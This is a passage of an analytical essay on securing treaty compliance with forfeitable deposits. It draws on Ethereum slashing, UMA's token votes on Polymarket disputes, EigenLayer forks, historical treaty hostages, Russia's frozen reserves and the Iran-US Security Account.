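Slashing adds no guarantee under the first two sets of conditions, because a well-designed system already stops any attacker below those limits from rewriting history. It helps only under the third set, against attackers with between one third and two thirds of the stake.

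Offline validators matter because a dishonest group can pretend that another group with equal stake was offline, build its own history in private, and publish it later. A newcomer sees two complete records and cannot tell which group was hiding. Any rule that punishes the dishonest group would punish the honest one if the roles were reversed. A treaty organisation would have the same trouble if two blocs each presented a consistent set of records and accused the other of fabrication.

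Suppose messages can be delayed indefinitely and operators are split into three equal groups. The first and third are honest but cannot reach each other. The second votes with both, so two conflicting histories each get two thirds of the vote. By the time the honest groups discover the conflict, the second may have sold its stake and left. To guard against this, Ethereum assumes that honest operators could contact each other outside the network within days or weeks in an emergency, so deposits have to stay locked for longer than that.

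The two-thirds limit applies to any system that keeps working when up to a third of the stake is hostile. Treaty members should not expect automatic forfeiture to work against a coalition of that size either, especially if the coalition also controls the body that holds the deposits.

### Leaving before the penalty

*Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (2022) uses the term "slashable safety" for the stronger guarantee that everyone identifies the offenders before they withdraw their stake. Buterin and Griffith's original design locked a departing validator's deposit for about four months. Ethereum now limits exits to 256 ETH of stake every 6.4 minutes, or 57,600 ETH a day. A single validator can leave in about a day when there is no queue, but a third of all staked ETH would take about 230 days to leave. Ethereum can still slash validators while they wait.

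Honest validators also have to wait to exit. *Ethereum's $2B Validator Exit Queue Tests Staking Liquidity* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the exit queue grew to more than $2 billion in October 2026, after an infrastructure incident led MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet maker, to begin precautionary withdrawals. At the maximum rate, a queue of that size takes about 13 days to clear. The Glamsterdam upgrade would make exits four times as fast, so a third of the stake could leave in about 58 days. According to notes from one of their meetings, Ethereum's developers had not settled whether this is safe, but they did not delay the change.

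Slashing cannot deter validators who have already withdrawn their deposits. A group that once held two thirds of the stake can use its old keys to sign a rival version of the chain's history. Buterin and Griffith propose that users' software should never reverse a final block, and should go online at least every month or two to check which blocks are final.

A treaty would need to lock deposits for much longer than Ethereum does. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice, while secret nuclear programmes have gone undetected for years. If deposits were returned at the end of the notice period, a state could cheat, withdraw and collect its money before inspectors found the site. The deposit would have to stay locked after withdrawal for about as long as violations usually take to discover. For weapons programmes that could mean ten years, and a government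 would hesitate to deposit billions for that long under a treaty it might later want to leave.

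## UMA's votes on disputes that no program can settle

However long a treaty locks a deposit, someone must decide whether the depositor violated the treaty. The oracle problem, a smart contract's dependence on outside reports, matters more for treaties than any flaw in bonds or fraud proofs because it arises with almost every violation. A false report could make an honest government lose its deposit or let a cheating one keep its own.

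UMA is designed to get such reports without trusting any single reporter. Owners of a cryptocurrency, also called UMA, vote on what happened. Its best-known user is Polymarket, a betting site where people buy shares in the possible answers to a question. A share in the winning answer pays $1, and the others become worthless. UMA offers to judge only real-world events that voters can check against credible public evidence, which excludes treaty violations that only intelligence services know about.

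Even events on a blockchain can need a human judge, because anyone can see the transactions but the ledger does not record who owns a wallet. In early December 2026, bettors were waiting for a ruling on activity in wallets thought to belong to Bitcoin's anonymous inventor, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

### From a proposed answer to a vote

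Every bet on Polymarket has written rules that name the evidence and the deadline. According to its manual, someone proposes an answer once the outcome is known and posts a bond, typically $750. Others have two hours to object by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer stands. If someone objects, there is a second proposal, and if that is also disputed, UMA's token holders decide. They debate the evidence in a chatroom for a day or two and then vote over about two days.

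Few questions reach a vote. About 1.5 percent of proposals are disputed, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). More than half of the disputes examined in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) arose because someone had proposed an answer too early.

Voters must stake their tokens, and each token counts as one vote. UMA's *DVM 2.0* sets out the rules introduced in 2023. An answer wins if at least 5 million tokens take part and 65 percent of all staked tokens agree on it. Otherwise the vote moves to another round. Anyone who votes against the winning answer or does not vote loses 0.1 percent of their stake to the voters who chose it.

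### Why it pays to predict the majority

Suppose a voter has staked 100,000 tokens and expects four fifths of the stake to end up on the winning side. The voter would lose 100 tokens on the losing side and gain 25 on the winning side, because the penalty on each losing token is split among four winning tokens.

| | Majority picks the true answer | Majority picks the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Voter picks the true answer | +25 | −100 |
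| Voter picks the false answer | −100 | +25 |

A voter earns the most by matching the majority, whichever answer is true. If m is the chance that the majority picks the true answer, voting for the true answer earns 25m − 100(1 − m) on average, and voting for the false one earns 25(1 − m) − 100m. The true vote earns more only when m is above one half, so a voter who is certain of the truth but expects the majority to get it wrong would earn more by voting with the majority.

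The usual defence is that voters who cannot coordinate expect each other to choose the truth (a "Schelling point"). OpenZeppelin (2020) explained in a security audit that UMA also keeps votes secret until voters reveal them, so that nobody can copy the majority. These defences are probably good enough for football results, but they are less reassuring when the evidence is unclear or when everyone knows how the largest token holders intend to vote.

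A bet on the outcome can easily outweigh the penalty, and UMA does not stop people from voting on questions they have bet on. If a token is worth $1, the voter in the table gives up at most $125 by choosing the wrong side. If that voter also holds a bet that pays $10,000 when the false answer wins, voting for the false answer is worthwhile once the vote raises its chance of winning by about 1.25 percentage points.

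### The Ukraine minerals deal

In March 2025 Polymarket's users were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, and trading had reached about $7 million. No qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed "yes" as the answer. Others objected, but UMA's voters confirmed the false answer.

A large token holder cast a substantial number of the "yes" votes, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Press reports put this holder's share at 5 million tokens, about a quarter of the total. The holder would have forfeited 5,000 tokens, worth less than $10,000, if "yes" had lost. Because "yes" won, the people who had voted for the truth paid the penalty instead.

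A quarter of the votes falls well short of 65 percent, so many others must have voted "yes" too. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, suggests that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth once large holders visibly back a false answer. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to refund them.

### President Zelensky's suit

Three months later, a dispute arose over the meaning of the word "suit", although the facts were public. Polymarket's users had bet about $200 million on whether President Zelensky would wear a suit before July. On 25 June he wore a dark jacket and matching trousers that the BBC and the New York Post, among others, called a suit, according to cryptonewz (2025).

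The first answer, on 1 July, was "yes", but someone objected, and UMA's voters decided on "no". They had a precedent, since UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Losing bettors accused large holders of manipulation. One prominent bettor complained that UMA's incentives reward people for voting with the perceived majority, which is what the payoff table predicts. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, replied, in an article by Tim Craig of DL News, that voters have a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules for the long-run health of the system.

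It is hard to say which answer was right, so this case is weaker evidence of a corrupt vote than the minerals deal is. But it is more worrying for treaty drafters, because better inspections would not have helped. Governments could agree on every measurement of a rocket and still disagree on whether it is a satellite launcher or a banned missile.

### New rules and a larger dispute

In August 2025 UMA restricted the right to propose answers on Polymarket to 37 approved addresses, though anyone could still dispute an answer (The Block, *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*). The list has evidently grown since then, because *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) counts 89 active proposers in November 2025. The busiest five made 71 percent of the proposals.

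The new rule was meant to prevent hasty answers and did not change the voting. Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes* reported that UMA's voters settled 230 contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, and that nine wallets had cast roughly half of all votes over three years. A Polymarket spokeswoman responded that only 0.2 percent of contracts lead to a vote. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reported that Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, conceded that the process was "messy" and promised improvements.

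A later dispute was over whether the United States and Iran had agreed to a permanent peace. Users had bet $479 million on whether the two countries would reach such a deal by various dates, including $177 million on 15 June, according to Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*. In mid-June the two governments announced a memorandum that declared a permanent end to military operations but also promised talks on a final agreement within 60 days. President Trump signed it on 17 June, after the 15 June deadline. He told reporters that day, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them," according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026).

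UMA's voters decided that a permanent deal had existed by 15 June. A bettor who had lost about $2,300 analysed the vote and found that seven of the 565 voters held 50.3 percent of the votes. He also linked at least three wallets that voted "yes" to bets on "yes". While voting was still open, The Block reported that more than 99 percent of the votes were for "yes", so about 98 percent would have been for "yes" even without those seven. Ynetnews therefore goes too far in concluding that seven people effectively decided the matter. The smaller voters may have agreed with the large ones or followed them to avoid the penalty.

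Earlier that month voters had ruled that Strategy, a company that owns a large amount of bitcoin, had not sold any by the end of May. The company had sold 32 bitcoins in the last week of May but disclosed the sale only after the deadline. Two traders sued Polymarket in July, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). A treaty could easily run into the same problem, because inspectors often discover a violation long after it happened.

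### What a verdict costs

Token juries have real advantages. Anyone can join, the jury can take on any question that people can put into words, and it usually rules within a week, whereas the Yukos shareholders are still trying to collect an award from 2014. The ledger also records every vote, which is how outsiders found out about the concentration of votes and the possible conflicts of interest. (In late 2025, 99.9 percent of first proposals matched the final answer, but this says little about accuracy, because a proposal that nobody disputes becomes the final answer.)

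The main objection is that a false verdict can be worth more than it costs. UMA is designed to keep the price of 51 percent of its tokens above the profit from corrupting a vote. But buyers still own the tokens afterwards, so they lose only the drop in the tokens' value. Suppose voters have staked 20 million tokens worth $1 each, and an attacker buys 13 million (65 percent) of them. If the price drops by 30 percent after the false verdict, the attack costs $3.9 million, and the next one is cheaper.

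The profit from a false verdict can be large because, as Liu and colleagues point out, shares in the wrong answer cost almost nothing once the truth is clear. If enough are for sale at 2 cents each, $100,000 buys shares that pay $5 million after the false verdict.

An answer needs 65 percent of the stake to win, so any group with more than 35 percent can block a decision. In October 2025 the five largest wallets held 45.6 percent of the votes, according to *SoK*.

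Liu and colleagues propose to match the jurors' stakes to the prize. If a false verdict is worth at most π, and attackers need a share α of the total stake W to win, the rule is

W ≥ π/α.

Attackers then risk at least αW, which is no less than π. For a prize of $10 million and a threshold of 65 percent, jurors must stake about $15.4 million in total. If someone appeals, a trusted reviewer examines the verdict and, if it is false, slashes the stakes of the jurors who voted for it. The false verdict still stands, but the people it harmed receive the slashed money as compensation.

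This would have made the minerals verdict much more expensive to arrange. It would not have helped much with the suit, because the proof assumes that every question has a right answer and that the reviewer finds it. The scheme would also be expensive for treaties. A state accused of a violation gains at least its deposit from a false acquittal, so with a deposit of $4 billion the jurors would have to stake about $6.2 billion. And if members trust the reviewer to find the right answer, they could ask the reviewer to decide the case directly.

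### EigenLayer's split token

Some blockchains let validators vote on offences that leave no proof. Web3 Foundation's *Slashing mechanisms* describes Polkadot's design, in which the signed votes then serve as evidence for the penalty. Voting does not help if most of the voters committed the offence.

EigenLayer, a restaking platform on Ethereum, proposed a remedy in its 2024 white paper on the EIGEN token for faults that all reasonable observers would recognise but no program can prove, such as a price feed that reports one bitcoin at one dollar. If most of the stakers behind the feed support the false price, a challenger can put up a large bond and create a second version of the token, in which the accused stakers' holdings no longer exist. Everyone else owns tokens in both versions. Users, exchanges and applications then choose which version to recognise, and the other loses its value.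 If they choose the challenger's version, the accused stakers are left with only worthless tokens; otherwise, the challenger loses the bond.

The threat is credible only where nearly everyone agrees on the facts. Users might have split into two lasting camps over Zelensky's suit. There seems to be no record of a contested split of EIGEN so far. Polymarket and UMA were exploring a new oracle with EigenLayer in August 2025, according to Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025). In late November 2026, disputes still went to UMA's voters under Polymarket's manual.

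Treaty members could do something similar by leaving a captured organisation and founding a new one without the violator. The violator would lose the benefits of membership even if it controlled the old organisation's votes. But it might keep its deposit, because $4 billion in a bank account cannot be duplicated the way a token can, and whoever controls the account decides which organisation gets the money.

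### A vote among treaty members

States already vote on treaty violations. In April 2021 the members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against. The organisation's investigators had attributed chemical attacks to the Syrian air force, so the members only had to decide how to respond.

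In some ways, governments make better jurors than token holders. Each has one vote, which nobody can buy on an exchange, and must cast it under its own name and defend an absurd verdict in public. But like token holders who have bet on the outcome, governments have a stake in it, because allies of the accused want an acquittal and its rivals want a conviction, whatever the evidence.

A deposit adds a financial interest in the verdict. Suppose a treaty has 100 members besides the accused, and a conviction needs two thirds of their votes. If the members share a forfeited deposit of $4 billion, each gains $40 million by convicting, which makes wrongful forfeiture more likely. The accused needs only 34 votes to avoid conviction, so it could offer each of those governments up to about $117 million in aid and still save money.

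A treaty should not copy UMA's penalty for dissent, which would encourage small states to vote with the great powers. *SoK* recommends secret ballots and small panels, with larger panels and higher fees on appeal. A secret ballot makes bribery harder because the briber cannot check how the bribed person voted. For a treaty, it would probably help more to have the facts decided by a panel of experts, drawn by lot from a list agreed in advance and paid the same whatever they decide.

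Careful drafting can also keep some questions from needing a jury. Polymarket settles bets on cryptocurrency prices with a fixed data feed and a formula, so nobody votes on them. A rule that a state forfeits its deposit if it refuses an inspection or files a declaration late would similarly leave little to interpret. Judges would still have to decide whether a state had run a secret weapons programme, and with billions of dollars at stake, a state that had run one would have a strong incentive to influence them.

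## The treaty hostages of 1748 and Russia's frozen reserves

Long before rulers had bank accounts, they secured their promises, usually by handing over hostages. Kosto (2012) points out in *Hostages in the Middle Ages* that medieval rulers gave hostages voluntarily to guarantee treaties, wartime commitments and even debts. If the giver broke the agreement, the holder could in principle kill the hostage. Kosto finds that givers often broke their agreements but holders rarely executed hostages. A hostage could therefore matter a great deal to the giver and still be a weak deterrent, because p, the chance of losing the deposit, was low even when the breach was public.

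In 1526 Francis I of France, a prisoner of the emperor Charles V, won his release by promising to give up Burgundy and sending his two eldest sons to Spain in his place. Once home, he kept Burgundy. Charles held the boys for four years and then returned them for two million gold crowns.

Hostage holders cheated too. In 1353 Zurich gave hostages to Duke Albert of Austria while arbitrators settled a dispute between them. The city accepted a ruling it thought unjust, but Albert made new demands and kept the hostages. In 1518 Christian II of Denmark received Swedish noblemen as security for peace talks outside Stockholm, and sailed home with them as soon as the wind changed.

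### Two noblemen for Cape Breton

The Peace of Aix-la-Chapelle, which ended the War of the Austrian Succession in October 1748, produced one of the last well-known cases of treaty hostages. Each side agreed to return its conquests. France had to leave the Low Countries within six weeks of ratification. Britain had to give back Louisbourg, a fortress on Cape Breton Island in what is now Canada, but nobody could say how long that would take because orders had to cross the Atlantic by ship. France would therefore have to withdraw first and trust Britain to return Louisbourg later.

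Article IX of the *Treaty of Aix la Chapelle* required Britain to send "two persons of rank and consideration" to France as hostages. They would stay until reliable news came that Britain had returned Cape Breton and its other conquests in the East and West Indies. Britain also had to return the fortress there with all the guns and stores found in it at its capture, as listed in the inventories.

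The British public was furious, mainly because France sent no hostages in return. According to *‘Persons of Rank and Distinction’* (Eagles, 2018), one newspaper correspondent suggested sending the negotiators themselves. Some people also doubted that the government could legally hand over members of Parliament. The government avoided this problem by choosing Lord Cathcart, a Scottish peer who had no seat in the House of Lords, and the Earl of Sussex, who was too young to take his.

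Cathcart and Sussex lived in Paris on their word of honour and dined privately with Louis XV. They asked their government for more money to entertain guests, and their worst difficulty was avoiding the exiled Stuart prince who claimed the British throne. At the end of August 1749 France said it was satisfied that the British had left Cape Breton. The two men were then free to go, but they stayed in France until October.

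The arrangement worked in the sense that Britain returned the fortress of Louisbourg. The two young hostages were probably not the reason, since they were enjoying themselves and keeping Louisbourg would have risked another war. They also served a narrower purpose than a deposit against secret weapons would, because they guaranteed a single public act that both sides could verify and that took less than a year.

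Herrmann and Palmieri (2005), in *A haunting figure*, connect the end of hostage-giving with the rise of the nation-state. A nobleman was a good pledge when a few people embodied the state, but the citizens of a nation-state are in theory equal and interchangeable. Wars also became too bitter for such courtesy. Victors began to hold territory instead, as Prussia did in northern France after 1871 until the French had paid for the war.

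### Schelling's cities and Williamson's princess

The economist Thomas Schelling revived the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked how parties can make promises believable when no court will enforce them, and exchanging hostages was one of the old answers. He described the nuclear "balance of terror" as a massive modern version of this exchange. Each side's missiles can reach the other's cities, so the people living there serve as hostages without leaving home.

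An odd conclusion follows, which is that protecting one's own people can be a hostile act. A state that could shoot down incoming missiles would have taken its hostages back and could attack more safely. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something like this in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences to two sites each. (The United States left that treaty in 2002.)

Nuclear hostages are a poor model for ordinary treaty enforcement, however. The penalty far exceeds any gain from cheating, but a government that carried it out would invite its own destruction, so nobody would believe a threat to destroy a city over a false inventory.

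Williamson, who compared the safeguards between trading partners to hostages, argued that a good hostage is valuable to the giver but worth little to the holder, who might otherwise invent a breach to keep it. In his example, a king has two daughters whom he loves equally, one beautiful and one ugly. The king should offer the ugly one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

The condition is easy to combine with the earlier inequality for a cheater who keeps the gain. Let D be the hostage's value to the giver and aD its value to the holder. Let R be what the holder would lose by seizing it without cause, including the benefits of the treaty and the trust of other states. The hostage deters the giver if D ≥ G/p, and the holder has no reason to seize it if aD ≤ R. Both can be true only if

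R ≥ aG/p.

In the earlier example of a $4 billion deposit against a gain of $1 billion, if the asset is worth as much to the holder as to the giver (a = 1), an unjustified seizure must cost the holder $4 billion too. If it is worth a tenth as much, $400 million is enough. If a program destroys the money after an offence, as Ethereum does with most of a large slashing penalty, a is zero, but the victims of the breach get no compensation.

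Gold does badly on this test because it is worth the same to everyone. In 1916 and 1917 Romania, largely under enemy occupation, sent about 91 tonnes of gold to Moscow for safekeeping, along with archives, paintings and antiquities. In January 1918 the new Soviet government broke off relations in a dispute over Bessarabia and confiscated all of it. Moscow returned many of the cultural objects in 1935 and 1956 but kept the gold. The gold was not a treaty hostage, but Moscow behaved as Williamson's argument would predict.

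Cultural treasures look like better deposits, because a national museum's best paintings mean a great deal to their own country and a foreign government could hardly sell them. But nobody can measure D reliably enough to check whether it exceeds G/p. A government fighting for its survival, or one that cares little about museums, might not mind losing them.

Human hostages are worth little to the holder, but the giver can send less important people than it promised. When the Swiss besieged Dijon in 1513, the French commander promised them four leading citizens as hostages and sent men of low rank instead. The Swiss went home, and the French king then rejected the agreement. Hostage-taking in war is now a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions, and few governments could credibly threaten to harm an innocent person because another government had broken a treaty.

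### Russia's reserves as an unplanned hostage

Foreign currency reserves are easier to seize than gold. They are mostly debts that foreign governments and banks owe to the central bank, so a foreign government can seize them without moving or selling anything.

Russia's central bank had about $643 billion in reserves on 18 February 2022, six days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By its own figures for the start of that year, gold stored in Russia made up about 22 percent of reserves and assets in China 17 percent. Germany accounted for 16 percent, France for 10, Japan for 9 and the United States for 6. The country shares are based on who owed the money, but many of the securities were on the books of Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds bonds and shares for banks and governments worldwide.

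Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others barred transactions with Russia's central bank, freezing about half of its reserves. Kommersant's *Echos* (2026) puts the frozen amount at around €300 billion, most of it at Euroclear.

These reserves became a hostage in February 2022, although nobody had designed them as a deposit. Russia kept the money abroad for the usual reasons, such as paying for imports and supporting the rouble, and no treaty had specified an offence, an amount or a judge.

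### Keep, spend or return

Over the following years most of the bonds at Euroclear matured and turned into cash, which Euroclear could not pay out. It invests this cash and does not owe Russia the interest. In its October 2026 results it reported €3.6 billion of income from the frozen assets, according to m24.ru's *Euroclear получил 3,6 млрд евро от замороженных российских активов* (2026). Since 2024 the EU has taken most of the resulting profit for Ukraine, and the G7 governments have arranged $50 billion of loans to be repaid from such profits. The holders have therefore spent the earnings but not the principal.

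The main legal objection to taking the principal is that international law protects a central bank's property abroad. Supporters of confiscation reply that Russia owes Ukraine far more than the frozen sum. In February 2025 the World Bank and its partners put the cost of reconstruction at $524 billion. Supporters add that states may answer a grave breach with countermeasures. But a countermeasure is supposed to be temporary and reversible, which fits a freeze much better than a confiscation.

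In 2025 the European Commission proposed a way to use the frozen reserves without confiscating them. Euroclear would lend the cash to the EU, which would lend it to Ukraine, and Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations. Russia would formally keep its claim on Euroclear. Belgium refused to agree unless the other members shared the whole risk, because a lost lawsuit or a sudden end to sanctions could leave Euroclear owing money it no longer had. In December 2025 the EU's leaders decided to borrow €90 billion on the markets for Ukraine instead, while reserving the right to use the Russian assets later. The EU had also just changed the legal basis of the freeze. Until then all members had to renew it every six months, so any one of them could have released the money.

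The dispute was still going on in late 2026. Russia's central bank had sued Euroclear in Moscow for €200 billion. On 23 July 2026, according to Kommersant, the EU changed its sanctions rules so that European courts could forbid claimants to enforce Russian judgments outside the EU. The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026) reported that in November the central bank asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff to Euroclear for documents that it said could show coordination over this change. The allegation is unproven, but a treaty depositor would also worry that the authorities that control the asset can rewrite the rules for getting it back.

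Euroclear itself does not want anyone to take the money. Its chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned in November 2026 that transferring the assets could bankrupt the company, since they were worth about €185 billion and made up more than 80 percent of its balance sheet (m24.ru's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026)). The governments with power over the holder are the ones tempted to take the money, so treaty drafters would have to consider which country's law governs the account as well as who runs it.

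Williamson's condition gives a rough idea of what restrains those governments. The assets are worth their full €185 billion to the EU, so R must be at least that large to make seizure financially unattractive. Euro-area governments owe roughly €14 trillion. If fear of confiscation raised their interest rates by a tenth of a percentage point, they would eventually pay an extra €14 billion a year, which would cancel the gain from seizure in about 13 years. Nobody knows whether rates would rise that much, or at all.

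### Why the reserves did not prevent the invasion

Russia invaded Ukraine despite a potential loss of €300 billion, which is far more than most deposits anyone would propose for a treaty. This is not strong evidence against deposits, because Russia probably did not expect the loss. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in March 2022 that nobody predicting Western sanctions could have imagined a freeze of the reserves. The West had not frozen them after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and its public warnings before the invasion concentrated on banks, technology and trade.

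Russia's investments support Lavrov's account. Between mid-2017 and January 2022 the central bank cut the dollar's share of its reserves from about 46 percent to 11 percent. It raised the yuan's share from almost nothing to 17 percent, but it also raised the euro's from about 25 to 34 percent. Russia seems to have been preparing for American sanctions without expecting Europe to join in. The move into yuan, together with the gold held in Russia, also put well over a third of the reserves out of Western reach, which shows that a depositor who can move its money before cheating can choose its own D.

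If Moscow had put the chance of a freeze at one in ten, the expected cost would have been at most €30 billion, and less if it hoped to recover the money in a later settlement. President Putin may well have valued control of Ukraine at more than that. The case is therefore little evidence of how a penalty announced in advance would have worked, though he might have accepted even a certain loss of €300 billion.

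Russia has kept fighting since the freeze, knowing exactly what it stands to lose, but this is not a fair test of a deposit either, because ending the war would not be enough to get the money back. The G7 governments have said that the assets will stay frozen until Russia pays for the damage it has caused, and that bill is larger than the assets. A hostage gives the side that handed it over a reason to behave only if good behaviour brings the hostage home, which France understood when it let Cathcart and Sussex go.

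### Have other states moved their money?

Urbain also said that international investors had begun to doubt the EU's respect for the rule of law, according to Vedomosti's *Euroclear предупредил об угрозе оттока инвестиций из Европы из-за активов РФ* (2026). She has an obvious interest in saying so, but there is some independent evidence. In a 2023 survey by the investment company Invesco, almost 60 percent of responding central banks said the freeze had made gold more attractive. The share keeping gold reserves at home had risen to 68 percent, from 50 percent in 2020. India increased the gold it held at home from about 300 tonnes in March 2022 to about 510 tonnes by September 2024.

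Central banks also bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold each year from 2022 to 2024, roughly twice their annual average in the decade before. Fear of sanctions cannot explain all of these purchases, since the largest buyer in 2024 was Poland, which supports the freeze and has little reason to expect one against itself.

Governments have not broadly abandoned the currencies of the countries that froze Russia's reserves. The euro made up about a fifth of the world's foreign currency reserves in 2021 and still did in 2025, while the dollar's share fell by only a few percentage points. This is partly because the alternatives are poor. Gold pays no interest, and China restricts the movement of money across its borders. Governments may also distinguish between freezing reserves and confiscating them. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Saudi Arabia had privately hinted it might sell some European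 bonds if the G7 confiscated the Russian assets, though the Saudi finance ministry denied making any threat.

So the freeze has made some states more careful about where they keep their assets, without driving most of them away. A treaty deposit would require more trust than ordinary reserves, because its owner could not withdraw it when relations worsened. Governments with poor relations with the West would probably refuse to place one in Brussels or New York, and would want a neutral holder or an asset the holder could not spend.

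## Escrow accounts for Iran and Libya

Iran and the United States agreed on neutral holders in January 1981, when they had no diplomatic relations and Iran was holding 52 Americans captive. Iranian students had seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and ten days later President Carter froze the Iranian state's assets in American banks. Algeria carried messages between the two governments, so the settlement takes the form of an Algerian statement, the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), which sets out what each side promised. Lawyers call it and its companion documents the Algiers Accords.

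### Captives and money in January 1981

Neither side wanted to go first. If Iran released the captives, the United States might keep the money, and if the United States paid, Iran might keep the captives. They solved this with an escrow account at the Bank of England, controlled by Algeria's central bank. As soon as both sides had signed on 19 January, the United States moved about $8 billion of Iranian assets into the account from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the foreign branches of American banks. Iran then knew that Washington no longer held the money, but it could not spend any until Algeria certified that all 52 captives had left Iran. They flew out on 20 January, and Algeria certified their departure the same day.

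Iran received roughly $2.9 billion of the $8 billion. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986) later described how $3.667 billion went to the Federal Reserve Bank, which used it to repay loans that groups of banks had made to Iran. Another $1.4 billion or so stayed in escrow to cover disputed bank debts. The exchange therefore had supporters among American banks as well as the captives' families.

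### The Security Account

American companies and individuals had also sued Iran over unpaid bills, broken contracts and confiscated property. The accords sent these claims to a new tribunal in The Hague with nine arbitrators, three chosen by each government and three from other countries. In return, the United States agreed to end the lawsuits in its courts and to cancel court orders that froze Iranian property. Those orders had been the claimants' best hope of getting paid, so the claimants needed a replacement for them.

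The replacement was the Security Account. Under the terms announced by the Government of Algeria, half of each transfer from Iran's deposits in the United States went to Iran and the other half went into the account, until it held $1 billion. The first transfer, of $2.038 billion on 17 August 1981, was enough to fill the account. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to make up the shortfall promptly. This duty would last until the Tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award against it. Iran would then get back whatever remained.

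The N.V. Settlement Bank, a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank, held the money. It opened the account in the name of Algeria's central bank as escrow agent, according to the Dutch text of the rules on Overheid.nl, a government website. Only the Tribunal could decide that Iran owed a claimant money, and the United States could not take money from the account without such an award. After an award, the Tribunal's president notified the Algerian bank, which told the Dutch bank to pay, and Iran could not block the payment.

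The Dutch and Algerian banks also protected themselves in their agreement with Iran's central bank and the Federal Reserve Bank. Parties can take some disputes to a court in Amsterdam, and neither bank has to obey a Tribunal ruling that harms its own rights. A treaty would probably have to offer similar terms, since few neutral institutions would agree to act as intermediaries between two hostile governments without them.

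The account worked for the claimants. The US State Department, quoted by The Jewish Press, says that the Tribunal resolved all of the roughly 4,700 private American claims within 20 years, and that these claims led to more than $2.5 billion in payments. By contrast, the Yukos shareholders have recovered almost nothing of an award 20 times that size.

Iran told the Tribunal that every award had come out of the Security Account. If so, at least $1.5 billion must have gone in after the first billion. Some of that may have been interest the account had earned rather than new money. In 1982 the United States had wanted to add the interest to the balance, while Iran had wanted to receive it. The Tribunal put it in a separate account that Iran could use to refill the Security Account. At the interest rates of the early 1980s, a billion dollars could earn around $100 million a year.

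### Iran stops refilling the account

Iran kept restoring the balance for about eleven years. On 5 November 1992, several large awards reduced it to $253.6 million. The Dutch bank reported the shortfall by telex the same day, but this time Iran did not make it up.

The United States filed a complaint in September 1993, and the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal ruled on it more than seven years later in *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000). Iran argued that the account only had to cover the remaining awards. It counted only two pending private claims, for no more than $62 million before interest. It also cited low oil prices and its long war with Iraq.

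The Tribunal held that the text clearly required $500 million. It reasoned that nobody could say how much would be "enough" without first deciding all the remaining cases, and that the two governments could have written a guarantee that shrank over time if they had wanted one. It therefore found that Iran had been in breach since 1992, but issued no order because it expected Iran to comply. One of the Iranian arbitrators objected, calling the required level "presently unnecessary and irrational".

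Iran did not comply, so the United States sued again. In the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the arbitrators conceded that their expectation "did not materialize" and "requested" Iran to refill the account, their usual wording for an order. They added that they had no power to enforce the order. They also refused a US request to suspend Iran's own claims until Iran paid, because their job was to decide claims.

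Nearly twelve years had passed since the shortfall. The breach was public from the first day and two rulings confirmed it, but Iran lost nothing. In the deterrence condition, p was therefore zero even though detection was certain.

No claimant seems to have gone unpaid. By the hearing in 2003, Iran could say that it had satisfied every private American award, and it had pledged to add money if a further award required it. The shortfall is therefore poor evidence that Iran would have left a claimant with nothing, but much better evidence that replenishment duties are unreliable. The first billion was safe because the United States already controlled it and sent it straight to the Dutch bank. Each refill depended on Iran's willingness to pay later, and a deposit is supposed to remove that dependence.

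A treaty that confiscates deposits in parts would face this problem after the first forfeiture. Leaving the interest in the account would restore the deposit only slowly. At 3.5 percent, a $4 billion deposit that had lost half its value would take about 20 years to recover.

The United States had suggested a faster way to restore the Security Account to $500 million, which was to pay any future awards in Iran's favour into it. The money would still have belonged to Iran. The Tribunal rejected this in 2000, although the two governments had voluntarily done the same with part of a settlement in 1996. Treaty drafters could make it automatic by diverting any payment due to a member with a depleted deposit into that deposit, but this would work only where the treaty provides for payments to members.

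Nobody seems to have published the account's balance in recent years, or a certificate closing it. The Tribunal is still open. An undated Mondaq article reports that, after hearings in 2019, the Tribunal was still considering Iran's largest claims against the United States, believed to be worth tens of billions of dollars. Xinhua's *US deposits $43m compensation in Iran's account at Dutch bank* (2023) reports that the United States paid an award to Iran through a bank in the Netherlands in October 2023, but does not say whether the money went into the Security Account.

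### Libya and the Lockerbie families

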